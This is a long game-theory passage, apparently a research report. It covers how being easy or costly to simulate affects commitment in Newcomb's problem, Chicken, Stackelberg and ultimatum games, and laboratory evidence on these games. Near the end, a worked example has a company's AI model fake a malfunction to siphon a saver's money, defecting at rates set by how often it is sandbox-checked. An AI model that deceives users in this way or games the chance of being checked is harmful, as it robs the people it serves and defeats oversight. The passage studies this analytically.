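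A commenter objected that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does if it can't prove anything either way about the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* has the predictor leave the box empty in that case, then works through two versions in which the agent and the predictor both decide by searching for mathematical proofs. It uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which describe the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

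In the version where the agent gets $1,000,000, the predictor searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches only through ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, so it can prove that taking one box will bring $1,000,000. It takes one box, and the box is full. In the other version, the agent searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the predictor searches through ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can't prove that the predictor reasons soundly, but it can retrace the predictor's search and establish what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both will bring $1,001,000, and if it is empty, a proof that taking both will bring $1,000. It takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this beforehand, so it leaves the box empty.

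The unlucky agent has more computing power than the lucky one, but it also has weaker axioms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. One commenter suggests that the unlucky agent may be right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Newcomb's problem does show how an agent can lose by treating someone else's decision as a fixed fact, but the predictor isn't bargaining for anything, so nobody else gains from the agent's loss.

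Slepnev also devised a bargaining version, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, who has only a vague idea of how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. This is what happens, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

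Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power could harm an agent. But the human has an ordinary first-mover advantage here. He has it only because the agent can simulate him, he knows that it can, and the agent responds to whatever it predicts. If he were wrong about the agent's abilities and the agent wrote 5, neither would get anything.

This is close to what Macé and colleagues had in mind, since the player who is easy to simulate gets the better deal. But the human doesn't have to be closed-minded for this to work. He could have intended to write 9, thought about fairness for the first time while picking up the pen, and written 5 instead. The agent would have foreseen that too, and written 5.

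## How much is it worth to be easier to simulate?

Macé and colleagues put no figures on their conjecture, but the payoffs in Chicken are enough to quantify it. The illustrative calculation below is original to this report. It assumes that the counterpart can give up some of its payoff to run a simulation, which is always accurate.

### When a counterpart bothers to look

Let *q* again be the probability that a normal counterpart assigns to Alice being firm. Without simulating her, it gets −10*q* on average from daring and −1 from swerving. Now suppose it can also simulate her, but doing so lowers its payoff by *c*, which might reflect money, computing time or delay. If it simulates, it swerves against a firm Alice and dares against a yielding one, for an average payoff of −*q* − *c*.

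Simulating takes *c* units from the counterpart's payoff, but it saves nine units compared with daring blind whenever Alice is firm, so it is better than daring blind if *q* exceeds *c*/9. Compared with swerving blind, simulating gains one unit whenever Alice is yielding, so it is better if *q* is below 1 − *c*. The counterpart simulates only if both conditions hold.

| Counterpart's average payoff | *q* = 0.03 | *q* = 0.7 |
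|---|---|---|
| Dare blind | −0.30 | −7.00 |
| Swerve blind | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Simulate at *c* = 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.79 |
| Simulate at *c* = 0.45 | −0.48 | −1.15 |

Suppose the counterpart puts the probability that Alice is firm, *q*, at only 0.03. If simulating her costs 0.09, it simulates and gives way if she is firm. If simulating costs 0.45, it does better to dare without simulating, and the two crash if Alice is firm. The lower cost is worth ten units to a firm Alice, while a yielding Alice gets −1 either way.

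At *q* = 0.7, the simulation cost instead matters to the yielding Alice. If the cost is low, the counterpart simulates her, learns that she will yield, and dares, so she gets −1. If the cost is high, the counterpart swerves to be safe, treating her as if she were firm, and she gets 0. A firm Alice gets 0 at both costs.

Lowering the cost of simulation therefore helps a firm Alice only within a narrow range of beliefs. Cutting it from 0.45 to 0.09 changes her result only if *q* is between 0.01 and 0.05. Below that range, her counterpart dares without simulating her at either cost, and above it, she wins at either cost. The same cut hurts a yielding Alice if *q* is between 0.55 and 0.91.

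*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a general measure of what simulation is worth to the player who does it. This measure, the value of information, is the payoff the player expects if it learns the other's choice and responds as well as possible, minus the best it could expect without learning it. Here that is the smaller of 9*q* and 1 − *q*. It peaks at 0.9 when *q* is 0.1, where the counterpart is indifferent between daring and swerving. If simulation costs more than 0.9, no normal counterpart will simulate, whatever it believes about Alice.

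The economist Robert Frank (1987) made a related point about people in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observing that it can be a great advantage in situations that require trust to be known as someone who blushes when lying. An honest person who blushes easily gains because others can rely on her. But if Alice would yield and hopes to pass for firm, she would rather not be so easy to read.

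### How many counterparts have to look

Alice will usually have to choose her policy without knowing how good a particular counterpart is at simulation, so she has to consider the reading rate *r*, the share of normal counterparts that learn her policy before they act. With *q* at 0.03, a normal counterpart simulates if its simulation cost is below 0.27 and otherwise dares, so *r* is the share of normal counterparts with costs below 0.27. If Alice switched to a policy that doubled everyone's simulation cost, only normal counterparts whose original cost was below 0.135 would still simulate her.

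As before, let *p* be the probability that the counterpart is crazy. If Alice is firm, she avoids a crash only when her counterpart is normal and has read her policy, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*. Otherwise the counterpart dares and they crash, so her average payoff is −10(1 − (1 − *p*)*r*). If she yields, every counterpart dares and she gets −1. Firmness is better only if (1 − *p*)*r* exceeds 0.9.

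When prediction is perfect, *r* is 1 and the condition becomes the earlier rule that *p* must be below 1/10. If 5 percent of counterparts are crazy, *r* must exceed about 0.947, so Alice loses the benefit of being firm if roughly one normal counterpart in nineteen fails to read her. If 10 percent or more are crazy, no reading rate is high enough.

The reading rate Alice needs depends on how much she loses in a crash. If she loses *k* units instead of ten, firmness is better only if (1 − *p*)*r* exceeds 1 − 1/*k*. Suppose 5 percent of counterparts are crazy. If she loses two units in a crash, a reading rate of about 0.53 is enough. If she loses a hundred, even a perfect reading rate is not enough, because she would lose too much in crashes with the crazy counterparts alone.

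In many bargaining situations, a commitment that the other side doesn't know about does less harm than it would in Chicken. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, with rejection leaving both with nothing. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) uses a version with four euros and offers in whole euros. A proposer who expects a purely selfish responder can offer one euro and expect it to be accepted. A proposer who knows that the responder is committed to rejecting anything below two euros does best to offer two. The responder therefore gains a euro from the commitment when the proposer knows about it and loses a euro when the proposer doesn't, so the commitment is worthwhile on average if more than half of proposers know. In Chicken, being firm gains Alice one unit when a counterpart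 reads her and loses her nine when it doesn't.

In evolutionary models, the advantage of rejecting low offers also depends on whether others can predict it. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compares several explanations of why people reject unfair offers. In models where proposers cannot find out the lowest offer a particular responder will accept, a disposition to reject low offers is never an advantage. These models predict that most people will have very low thresholds and that higher ones will be progressively rarer, but laboratory experiments do not find this pattern. If proposers can find out a responder's threshold, they will offer little to a responder who accepts little, so rejecting low offers can be an advantage.

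Philosophers have also considered agents that others can only partly read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes David Gauthier's idea of a transparent player, whose intentions others can see completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but our success in predicting each other suggests we are at least "translucent". Firms and countries that have to deliberate in public may be more transparent than individuals. The reading rate is a crude measure of translucency, since it treats each counterpart as seeing either everything or nothing.

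These thresholds assume that counterparts who haven't read Alice dare because they put *q* below 1/10. If they put it higher and swerve, only the crazy ones crash into a firm Alice. With *p* at 0.05, she then averages −0.5 however often she is read, so being easier to simulate is worth nothing to her. Being read still hurts a yielding Alice, who now wins against every normal counterpart that doesn't read her. Firmness then beats yielding if *r* exceeds about 0.47.

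### What closed-mindedness gains and what it costs

Two versions of Alice both respond to a dare by daring. One is closed-minded, and 99 percent of normal counterparts predict her response correctly. The other is open-minded and would still dare after thinking things over, but this is harder to establish, so only 90 percent predict it. Normal counterparts who fail to predict her response dare. If 5 percent of all counterparts are crazy, the closed-minded Alice averages −0.595 and the open-minded one −1.45, a difference of 10 × 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.855.

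This is the benefit the conjecture describes, but it overstates Alice's gain if she knows how poorly counterparts read her. At a reading rate of 0.90, an open-minded Alice does better to yield and take −1, and becoming closed-minded improves on that by only 0.405.

Closed-mindedness hurts Alice when she should have revised her plan. Suppose a kind of counterpart she has never conceived of, perhaps one that has bound itself to a principle of fairness, raises the share that dare regardless from 5 percent to 50 percent. (A reader of Macé and colleagues pointed out that a "crazy" opponent could equally be a normal one that committed first.) The closed-minded Alice keeps daring and averages −5.05. An open-minded Alice who thinks of the new kind of counterpart and judges its frequency correctly will swerve and get −1. Refusing to revise therefore lowers Alice's average payoff by 4.05, nearly five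 times what she gained by being easier to read.

Let *s* be the probability that Alice is in this second situation. Being closed-minded gains her 0.855 in the first situation and loses her 4.05 in the second, so it benefits her on average only if *s* is below about 17 percent. If the open-minded Alice would sensibly have yielded in the first situation, *s* must be below about 9 percent. If the surprise is milder, and the unforeseen counterparts bring the share that dare regardless only to a fifth, the closed-minded Alice averages −2.08 and the 17 percent limit rises to about 44 percent.

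Alice could estimate *s* from how often unforeseen events have upset similar plans, since she can't list the things she hasn't thought of. This estimate will be unreliable if the present negotiation is unlike earlier ones. The limits on *s* hold only if she revises towards the truth.

### Between open and closed

Alice might keep her freedom to revise but publish her rule for doing so. Macé and colleagues favour giving an agent principles for assigning priors to whatever possibilities it becomes aware of, and a counterpart could inspect such principles in advance. Suppose publication raises the open-minded Alice's reading rate from 0.90 to 0.96. With 5 percent of counterparts crazy, daring then brings her −0.88, slightly better than yielding, and she recovers two-thirds of the closed-minded Alice's advantage. She can still swerve when half of counterparts would dare regardless. On these figures,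 the published rule beats closed-mindedness once *s* is above about 7 percent.

How much an agent gains from being easier to simulate depends largely on its rule. If Alice publishes that she will spread her probability evenly over the types she can think of, a normal counterpart can see that a single dare will make her swerve, so publication would help it exploit her. A public rule may also be hard to apply. Macé and colleagues suggest that a complete procedure could favour simple or natural hypotheses, but expect that this would often be too demanding to compute. One commenter doubted that any of the approaches they mention was even a useful starting point yet.

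Alice could also bind herself for a limited time. Suppose she has a 2 percent chance each day of coming across a good reason to revise. If a commitment has to last a week before the encounter, she has about a 13 percent chance of regretting it, which is within the 17 percent limit. If it has to last a month, the chance is about 45 percent. An expiry date works only if the counterpart has to act before it, because a counterpart that can wait will let the commitment run out and then dare.

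If a commitment may lapse at any moment, the counterpart has no date to wait for. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models something similar in central banking, called quasi commitment. A central bank makes the best plan it can, is tempted to abandon it, and gives in with a constant probability that the public knows. Full commitment and complete discretion are the two extremes of this model.

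In Chicken, a commitment that sometimes lapses can do better than one that never does. Suppose a random device releases Alice from her commitment half the time, and her counterpart knows the odds but can't predict the outcome. A normal counterpart that has read this policy expects −5 from daring, so it still swerves, as it would for any chance of release below 90 percent. Against a counterpart that dares anyway, Alice now crashes only half the time and averages −5.5 instead of −10. With a reading rate of 0.99 and 5 percent of counterparts crazy, her overall average improves from −0.595 to −0.327. But if the counterpart can also simulate the random device, it will dare whenever the device is about to release her.

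Alice could also be closed-minded about only one question, such as how she responds to a dare, and stay open to new ideas about everything else. A counterpart in Chicken could predict her response as easily as if she were fully closed-minded, and she would avoid being stuck with outdated plans elsewhere. She would still be unable to use new ideas about how to respond to dares. Closing a question this way makes sense when others are likely to misread her on it and she is unlikely to learn anything important about it.

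The unexploitable agent of Macé and colleagues is more selectively closed-minded, refusing to revise only where revising would let an adversary exploit it. In Chicken, a counterpart can easily predict what it will do because it always dares. In other games, a counterpart might have to work out the agent's new prior and new best policy just to learn whether it would refuse to revise. The same work made the open-minded agent hard to simulate, so avoiding exploitation doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to simulate.

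### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that normal counterparts reason perfectly and take every available advantage, but people don't seem to behave this way. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), players could make credible commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders used commitments to their advantage, but less than theory predicted.

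The model also assumes that the counterpart has to play. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that if proposers can pick their partners, they will prefer responders who reject less. An agent that everyone can see is firm may therefore win its encounters but have fewer of them. Having fewer encounters is no loss in Chicken, where nobody gains by meeting Alice, but it could outweigh everything else for a trader who needs customers.

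The most important simplification is that *q*, the counterpart's initial belief about how likely Alice is to be firm, stays the same however easy it becomes to check. Real counterparts would have some idea of why an agent like Alice might choose to be firm. If they knew that she was closed-minded and had planned to dare, that alone would raise *q*, perhaps enough to make them swerve without simulating her.

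Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with others disposed to cooperate faced a similar difficulty. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) examines how translucent people would have to be for the argument to work, and finds the further flaw that it arguably applies only to a single rational actor entering a population of people who just follow simple rules. Alice is in much the same position in this calculation, because she chooses her policy while everyone else's beliefs stay fixed. Kovařík and colleagues show that when both sides choose, the chance of meeting a firm player can change with the cost of simulation, and lowering that cost need not lead to more simulation.

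## Why would anyone pay to check a commitment they already expect?

So far the counterpart's belief about Alice, *q*, has stayed fixed while the cost of simulating her changed. In equilibrium that belief has to be correct. If Alice is certain to be firm, her counterpart is certain of it too, so *q* is 1 and the value of information, the smaller of 9*q* and 1 − *q*, is zero. The counterpart won't give up any payoff for a simulation that only confirms what it already believes. But if nobody is going to check, Alice has no reason to be firm. If she yielded instead, normal counterparts would still swerve, because they would still expect her to be firm, and she would no longer crash into the crazy ones.

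If this argument is right, making a policy easier to simulate achieves nothing unless simulating it takes no resources at all. Game theorists have debated the argument for thirty years, mostly using examples of competing firms.

### A leader nobody checks

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) uses a game between two firms. The leader chooses a normal or large output, then the follower chooses a normal or small one. Each payoff pair lists the leader's payoff first.

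| | Follower: normal output | Follower: small output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: normal output | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large output | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

Suppose the follower can't see the leader's output. The normal output is better for her whatever he does, since she gets 6 rather than 4 if he chooses the normal output and 10 rather than 7 if he cuts his. He knows this, so he chooses the normal output too, and both get 6. If he can see her output, he cuts his own when hers is large, because that gets him 2 rather than 1. She therefore chooses the large output and gets 7 while he gets 2, so being able to commit where he can see it gains her one unit.

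In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell asked what happens if the follower sees the leader's move almost perfectly. Suppose he gets a report that is right 99 times in 100, and both firms expect her to produce the large amount and him the small one. He is certain that she produced the large amount, so if the report shows the normal amount, he concludes that it is wrong and still produces the small amount. Since the report never changes what he does, she may as well produce the normal amount and earn 10. He can foresee this, so the firms' original expectations can't hold. If neither firm randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to produce the normal amount.

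Bagwell proved in general that, however small the noise, the game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes (those in which nobody randomises) as one in which both players move simultaneously. He assumed that any report can follow any move. Huck and Müller (1998) point out in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that the follower must also have a single best response to each move.

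Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, replaced the noise with a price. The follower sees the leader's move exactly if he pays, and otherwise sees nothing. In every pure-strategy equilibrium he doesn't pay, whatever the price, and the leader gains nothing by moving first. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found the same in many standard models of competition in quantities and prices. When looking has a small cost, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not look at all.

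These leaders never commit because they expect nobody to check. They couldn't break a commitment once they had made it, since they can't take back their moves.

In Chicken, unlike the two-firm game, Alice's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium when neither side can see the other's choice, provided there are no crazy counterparts. Bagwell's result therefore doesn't rule that outcome out, but it does mean she can't bring it about by choosing first. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, calls commitment worthless if a player could get the same best payoff in some equilibrium without it. By that definition it is worthless to Alice here, although without commitment she might just as easily end up in the equilibrium where she yields. Hancart gives conditions under which commitment is worthless in this sense, but the other player in his model always knows what the commitment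 is, so his result doesn't depend on noise or cost.

### Being seen by chance

In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's next model, the follower sees the leader's output with some probability, which plays the same role as the reading rate *r*. The follower knows whether he has seen the output, but the leader knows only *r*.

Suppose everyone expects the normal output, so a follower who sees nothing chooses the normal output too. If the leader switches to the large output, she gets 7 when he sees it and 4 when he doesn't. If he sees it with probability *r*, she averages 4 + 3*r*, which beats the 6 she gets from the normal output only if *r* is above 2/3.

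Now suppose everyone expects the leader to produce the large output, so a follower who sees nothing produces the small amount. The leader gets 7 by doing what he expects. If she cuts back, she gets 6 when he sees it, which happens with probability *r*, and 10 when he doesn't. Her average is 10 − 4*r*, which is more than 7 if *r* is below 3/4.

The only pure equilibrium is therefore the normal output when the reading rate *r* is below 2/3 and the large output when *r* is above 3/4. Between those values, neither expectation is stable, so the leader randomises, choosing the normal output one time in three. Her average payoff rises from 6 to 7 as *r* increases across this range, and is 6.4 when *r* is 0.7.

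Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer measure the value of information by comparing a follower who sees the leader's move with one who doesn't, within the same equilibrium. When the leader doesn't randomise, both followers do equally well, so the information is worth nothing. When she does, the follower who sees her move averages 10/3 and the other averages 8/3, so the information is worth 2/3.

Above 3/4, commitment is worth one unit to the leader even though seeing it is worth nothing to the follower. This is possible because he sees it whether or not he wants to. If he had to choose to look, he would stop, and she would go back to the normal output. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment benefits the leader if the follower either can't avoid seeing it or gains something by looking. The perfect predictor in Macé and colleagues' model can't avoid knowing Alice's policy, so the objection doesn't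 apply to it. But many less capable counterparts will have to decide whether simulating her is worth the effort.

### Leaving the follower in doubt

In a 1997 reply to Bagwell, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens argued that he had no good reason to focus on pure strategies. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, his noisy games always have a mixed-strategy equilibrium (one in which players randomise) whose outcome approaches the leader's preferred outcome as the noise disappears. In this equilibrium the leader nearly always makes the move she would like to commit to, but occasionally she doesn't. A surprising report may therefore be true, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously.

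Even slight doubt about the leader's commitment can be enough for a report on her choice to change what the follower does. In the two-firm game, the follower does better with the normal output if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the leader chose it too. Suppose he starts by giving this a 1 percent chance, then receives a 99 percent accurate report that she chose the normal output. A rare lapse by the leader and a rare error in the report are equally likely explanations, so his estimate rises to 50 percent and he chooses the normal output. Any initial doubt above about half a percent would be enough.

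Várdy also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the whole value of commitment if the cost of looking is small enough. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example has no cost of looking, but its payoffs can show how such an equilibrium works if we add a cost of 0.1 for the follower. The leader chooses the large output 95 percent of the time and the normal output otherwise. The follower looks three-quarters of the time, and otherwise produces the small amount without looking. Looking gains him two units when she has chosen the normal output and nothing when she has chosen the large one, so on average it is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which equals its cost. The leader gets 7 from the large output. From the normal output she gets 6 if he looks and 10 if he doesn't, which also averages 7. Neither can do better by changing strategy, and the leader gets as much as she would if he could observe her output for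 free.

If the cost of looking falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the leader lapses 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The follower still looks three-quarters of the time, and the leader still gets 7. The lower cost makes the leader more reliable but no better off. A lower cost helps her only if it was previously above 2/3. Looking is never worth more than that in this game, so at a higher cost the follower never looks.

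It isn't clear that players would reach this equilibrium. At a cost of 0.1 the game also has a pure equilibrium and a second mixed one, and the leader gets only 6 in both. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the leader's preferred outcome in the noisy games. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that Oechssler and Schlag reached the opposite conclusion in 2000, finding that nearly all the evolutionary and learning processes they studied led to the outcome in which commitment has no value.

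A leader can also commit to a mixture of actions if followers can observe the odds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which this raises her payoff from 2 to 3.5. The best mixture is exactly half and half, which leaves the follower indifferent between his two options. If she plays her first action slightly more often than that, he switches and she gets only about 1.5. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) describes another game whose best commitment is an even mixture, and there the leader's advantage disappears once the follower is uncertain about the odds. A leader who depends on exact odds therefore needs followers to know them exactly, whereas a simple firm rule leaves more room for error.

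### Lobbyists and long jumpers

Mixed strategies don't always restore the value of commitment. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares two kinds of competition that look alike when observation is free.

In a model called a contest, the follower can pay to learn how much effort the leader has made, but not how well it has worked. For example, a lobbying group may discover that its rival has hired an expensive firm, but it won't know whether the money was well spent until the legislature votes. In a model called a tournament, the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, which also depends on luck. A long jumper can see how far a rival has jumped without knowing how hard the rival tried.

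In the contest, any cost of looking destroys the value of commitment, even when players may randomise. The leader can choose any level of effort, and her payoff is strictly concave, so it has a single peak. However likely she thinks the follower is to look, one level of effort is better for her than all the others. She would like to keep him guessing, but she always chooses that level, and he can work out what it is, so he doesn't pay to look. The leader in the two-firm game could randomise because she had two separate options that could be equally good.

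In the tournament, the follower may know exactly how much effort the leader will make but not how well she has done. If the cost of checking is low enough, he looks at her result and responds to it. She can therefore influence him through her effort, and commitment keeps its full value.

Pelosse changes the contest by letting the follower choose how precisely to observe the leader's effort. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, he finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment when the leader is the favourite. She earns more than she would if the follower saw her effort perfectly for free. But he describes the leader as handing the choice to a trustworthy party who randomises for her, which seems to assume away the temptation that prevented Morgan and Várdy's leader from randomising.

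Work on games with a continuous range of actions is still developing. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, extend a standard equilibrium concept to such games and apply it to two firms that move in turn with noisy observation. Their definition excludes games in which a follower sees a continuous choice exactly.

The difference between contests and tournaments suggests a problem for the conjecture. A closed-minded Alice resembles the lobbying group, since a counterpart that correctly expects her plan would learn nothing by simulating her. An open-minded Alice is closer to the long jumper. Even a counterpart that knows her rule for revising may not know what a dare would make her think of, so it has a reason to simulate her, and the simulation will also show whether she is firm. Closing her mind makes Alice easier to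 simulate, but it can also remove the reason for doing so. Cultivating unpredictable ideas could still hurt her, because if many of them would make her yield, counterparts that simulate her will often find that they can safely dare.

### How sure can a follower be?

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that the original objection applies to many real situations. It holds only if the follower has no uncertainty about the leader. In practice, he may wonder whether she is rational, what she wants, or what she believes about him. The objection also treats what he infers from her incentives as if he had observed it. If he has any doubt left and the answer would affect what he does, checking is worth something to him.

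Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that commitment can regain its value, even without randomising, if the leader has private information that affects her choice. The follower may know what each type of leader would do without knowing which type he faces. Morgan and Várdy found that commitment also regains its value under quantal response, where players usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. The leader's occasional mistakes give the follower a reason to check her move, as deliberate randomising does in the mixed equilibria.

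Still, the follower will pay to look only if looking is worth more than it costs, and Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument shows just that it is worth something. If he thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the leader secretly chose the normal output, looking is worth 0.02 to him. He will look if it costs 0.01 but not if it costs 0.1.

What the follower is unsure about also matters. In standard models of reputation, a firm sells to a long series of customers who see only noisy signs of its quality. If they think there is even a small chance that the firm is committed to high quality, a patient firm that isn't committed can earn almost as much as one that is. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, supposes that customers expect a committed firm to get good results slightly more often than any firm actually can. The firm's good results are then always slightly too few to convince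 them that it is committed.

In one of Vong's examples, a firm gets 2 if customers trust it to provide high quality and 1 if it provides low quality to customers who expect that. Suppose high quality produces good results 70 percent of the time and low quality 50 percent. By Vong's formula, the customers' mistake limits even a very patient firm to 1, however small the mistake is. A counterpart might similarly misjudge Alice if it thinks a truly committed agent would look slightly different, but it has less room for this mistake if it can simulate her response to a dare.

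### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. If the leader made the committed move and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower earned 2.40. If both played as they would without commitment, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower earned 4.80.

In one group of forty, followers saw the leaders' moves exactly. In two other groups of forty, followers received reports that were wrong 1 percent of the time in one group and 10 percent in the other. Students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a report would be accurate. The leader's real move stayed in a sealed envelope until the follower had responded. Students played five rounds, each with a new partner.

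With 1 percent noise, thirteen of the twenty leaders made the committed move in the first round and nineteen did so in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from seven to fourteen. When another twenty-two students played ten rounds with 10 percent noise, three of their eleven leaders made the committed move at first, and nine did in each of the last three rounds.

Followers mostly treated the reports as fact. In the noisy sessions, they refused to give way in only 16 of the 212 cases (7.5 percent) where the leader was reported to have committed, compared with 10.4 percent when they could see the move itself. Leaders seem to have learned that followers would respond, and committed more often. Bagwell's prediction was more accurate among beginners. In the first round with 10 percent noise, half of the pairs reached the outcome they would have reached without commitment.

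The results are closer to van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, in which leaders commit 99 percent of the time when the noise is 1 percent and 90 percent of the time when it is 10 percent. Huck and Müller could not statistically reject these rates for the final rounds, though the samples were small. In this equilibrium a leader earns about 4.78 marks per round at the lower noise level and 4.60 at the higher one, so more accurate reports help her. A lower price for looking, by contrast, made no difference to the leader in the two-firm game.

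Followers in this experiment got their reports for free, so it doesn't show whether they would have paid for them. Morgan and Várdy tested that in a separate experiment in 2004. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, commitment kept its value only when looking was cheap. This is the most direct evidence for the conjecture so far, because it suggests that the cost of checking affects how well a commitment works. In other experiments, where chance decided whether the follower saw the move, leaders' gains from commitment stayed the same or grew as the chance of being seen rose, roughly as theory predicts. In the two-option games, however, followers only had to learn which move the leader had made, not analyse a complicated policy.

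### When cheaper simulation still helps

The objection is strongest when a counterpart forms its expectations only by reasoning about what Alice ought to do. If she secretly chose to yield, the counterpart would still expect her to be firm. A counterpart that expects firmness because it has analysed her policy would have noticed the change. It may be as certain as the first, but its certainty comes from having already checked. Easier simulation can therefore help Alice create the expectation, even if nobody would spend resources to confirm it afterwards.

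Lowering the cost of simulation affects a counterpart that would otherwise swerve only if its doubt that Alice is firm, 1 − *q*, remains large enough to make simulation worthwhile. Becoming closed-minded could reduce both the cost and the doubt. Suppose simulation costs 0.09 and a counterpart is 90 percent sure that Alice is firm. It simulates her because its doubt, 0.10, exceeds the cost. If she becomes closed-minded, the cost might fall to 0.03. But if the counterpart hears about the change and becomes 98 percent sure that she is firm, its doubt falls to 0.02, below the new cost, and it stops simulating her.

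This does not harm an Alice who is already bound to be firm, since the counterpart swerves without checking. But it benefits an agent with the same reputation that would secretly yield, because that agent avoids crashes with crazy counterparts. If agents can choose which kind to be, more of them will choose to yield, until counterparts doubt them enough for checking to be worthwhile again.

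## What happens in equilibrium when one agent can simulate the other?

Counterparts stop checking an agent they expect to be firm, and agents start to yield once nobody checks them. To find the equilibrium, we have to solve for the agent's policy and the counterpart's decision to simulate at the same time. Kovařík and colleagues worked out how to do this for any two-player game in which one player can simulate the other.

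### Adding simulation to a game

The model starts with an ordinary game in which two players choose their actions without seeing each other's choice. It then gives one player, the simulator, an extra action, which is to learn what the other player is about to do and play the best response. The simulator gets the payoff from that response, minus an amount *c* for simulating. The simulated player gets her usual payoff from the same pair of actions. She doesn't learn whether she has been simulated, or at least can't react to it.

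The result is another ordinary game with one more row in its payoff table, so the usual methods for finding equilibria still work. Várdy analysed the same set-up for firms in 2004, as Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) note in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. He studied the value of commitment to the leader, whereas the newer work is mostly about when simulation makes both players better off.

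The simulator always simulates if the value of information is above *c* and never does if it is below *c*. An equilibrium in which it simulates only some of the time therefore requires the value of information to equal *c*. That value depends on how the simulated player behaves, so she has to be just unpredictable enough to make the two equal.

### A saver and an AI assistant

In the 2023 paper's main example, a saver with $100,000 is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which she and the company split. But the company may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. The table shows payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the saver's first. In the last row, she pays a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do.

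| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Saver trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Saver walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Saver simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, the saver walks out and neither she nor the company earns anything. She would trust the AI only if she thought the chance of defection was at most one in five, but a company that expected her trust would always defect.

Even when she can simulate the AI, it can't be an equilibrium for her to always do so and for the AI to always cooperate. If the AI always cooperated, she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating it, and the company could then cheat her. So in equilibrium both sides have to leave some doubt about what they will do.

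Simulating the AI always costs the saver 7, and it saves her 100 whenever the AI would have defected. She is therefore indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly if the AI defects 7% of the time. The company earns 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, the company earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise.

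In this equilibrium the saver averages 16.25 and the company 25, so simulation makes both better off. But the old outcome is still possible. If the AI would defect at least 72 percent of the time, checking isn't worth $7,000, and the saver walks out without simulating.

### How the cost affects behaviour

If the programmer charges $14,000 instead of $7,000, the saver still hires him five times in six in the equilibrium with simulation. That rate keeps the company indifferent, and the higher fee doesn't change it because the company doesn't pay the programmer. Instead, the AI's defection rate rises to 14 percent, which lowers the saver's average to 7.5 and leaves the company's at 25. The same pattern holds for any cost up to $20,000, above which she never simulates. Within that range, how often she simulates depends on how much the company can gain by defecting. If it could gain only 50, she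 would need to simulate only half the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is typical. The equilibria change abruptly at a finite number of simulation costs. Between these break points, changing the cost leaves the simulator's strategy the same and shifts the simulated player's strategy in proportion to the change. Lowering the cost therefore needn't lead to more simulation, and it changes the simulated player's payoff only if the cost crosses a break point.

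If simulation is expensive enough, nobody uses it and the players play the original game. If someone subsidises it, so that *c* is negative, the simulator does best to simulate whatever it expects the other player to do, since it both gets paid and learns something. The simulated player knows this, so she picks the action whose best response suits her most. This makes her a Stackelberg leader who can commit to any single action. Macé and colleagues' perfect predictor puts Alice in the same position without a subsidy.

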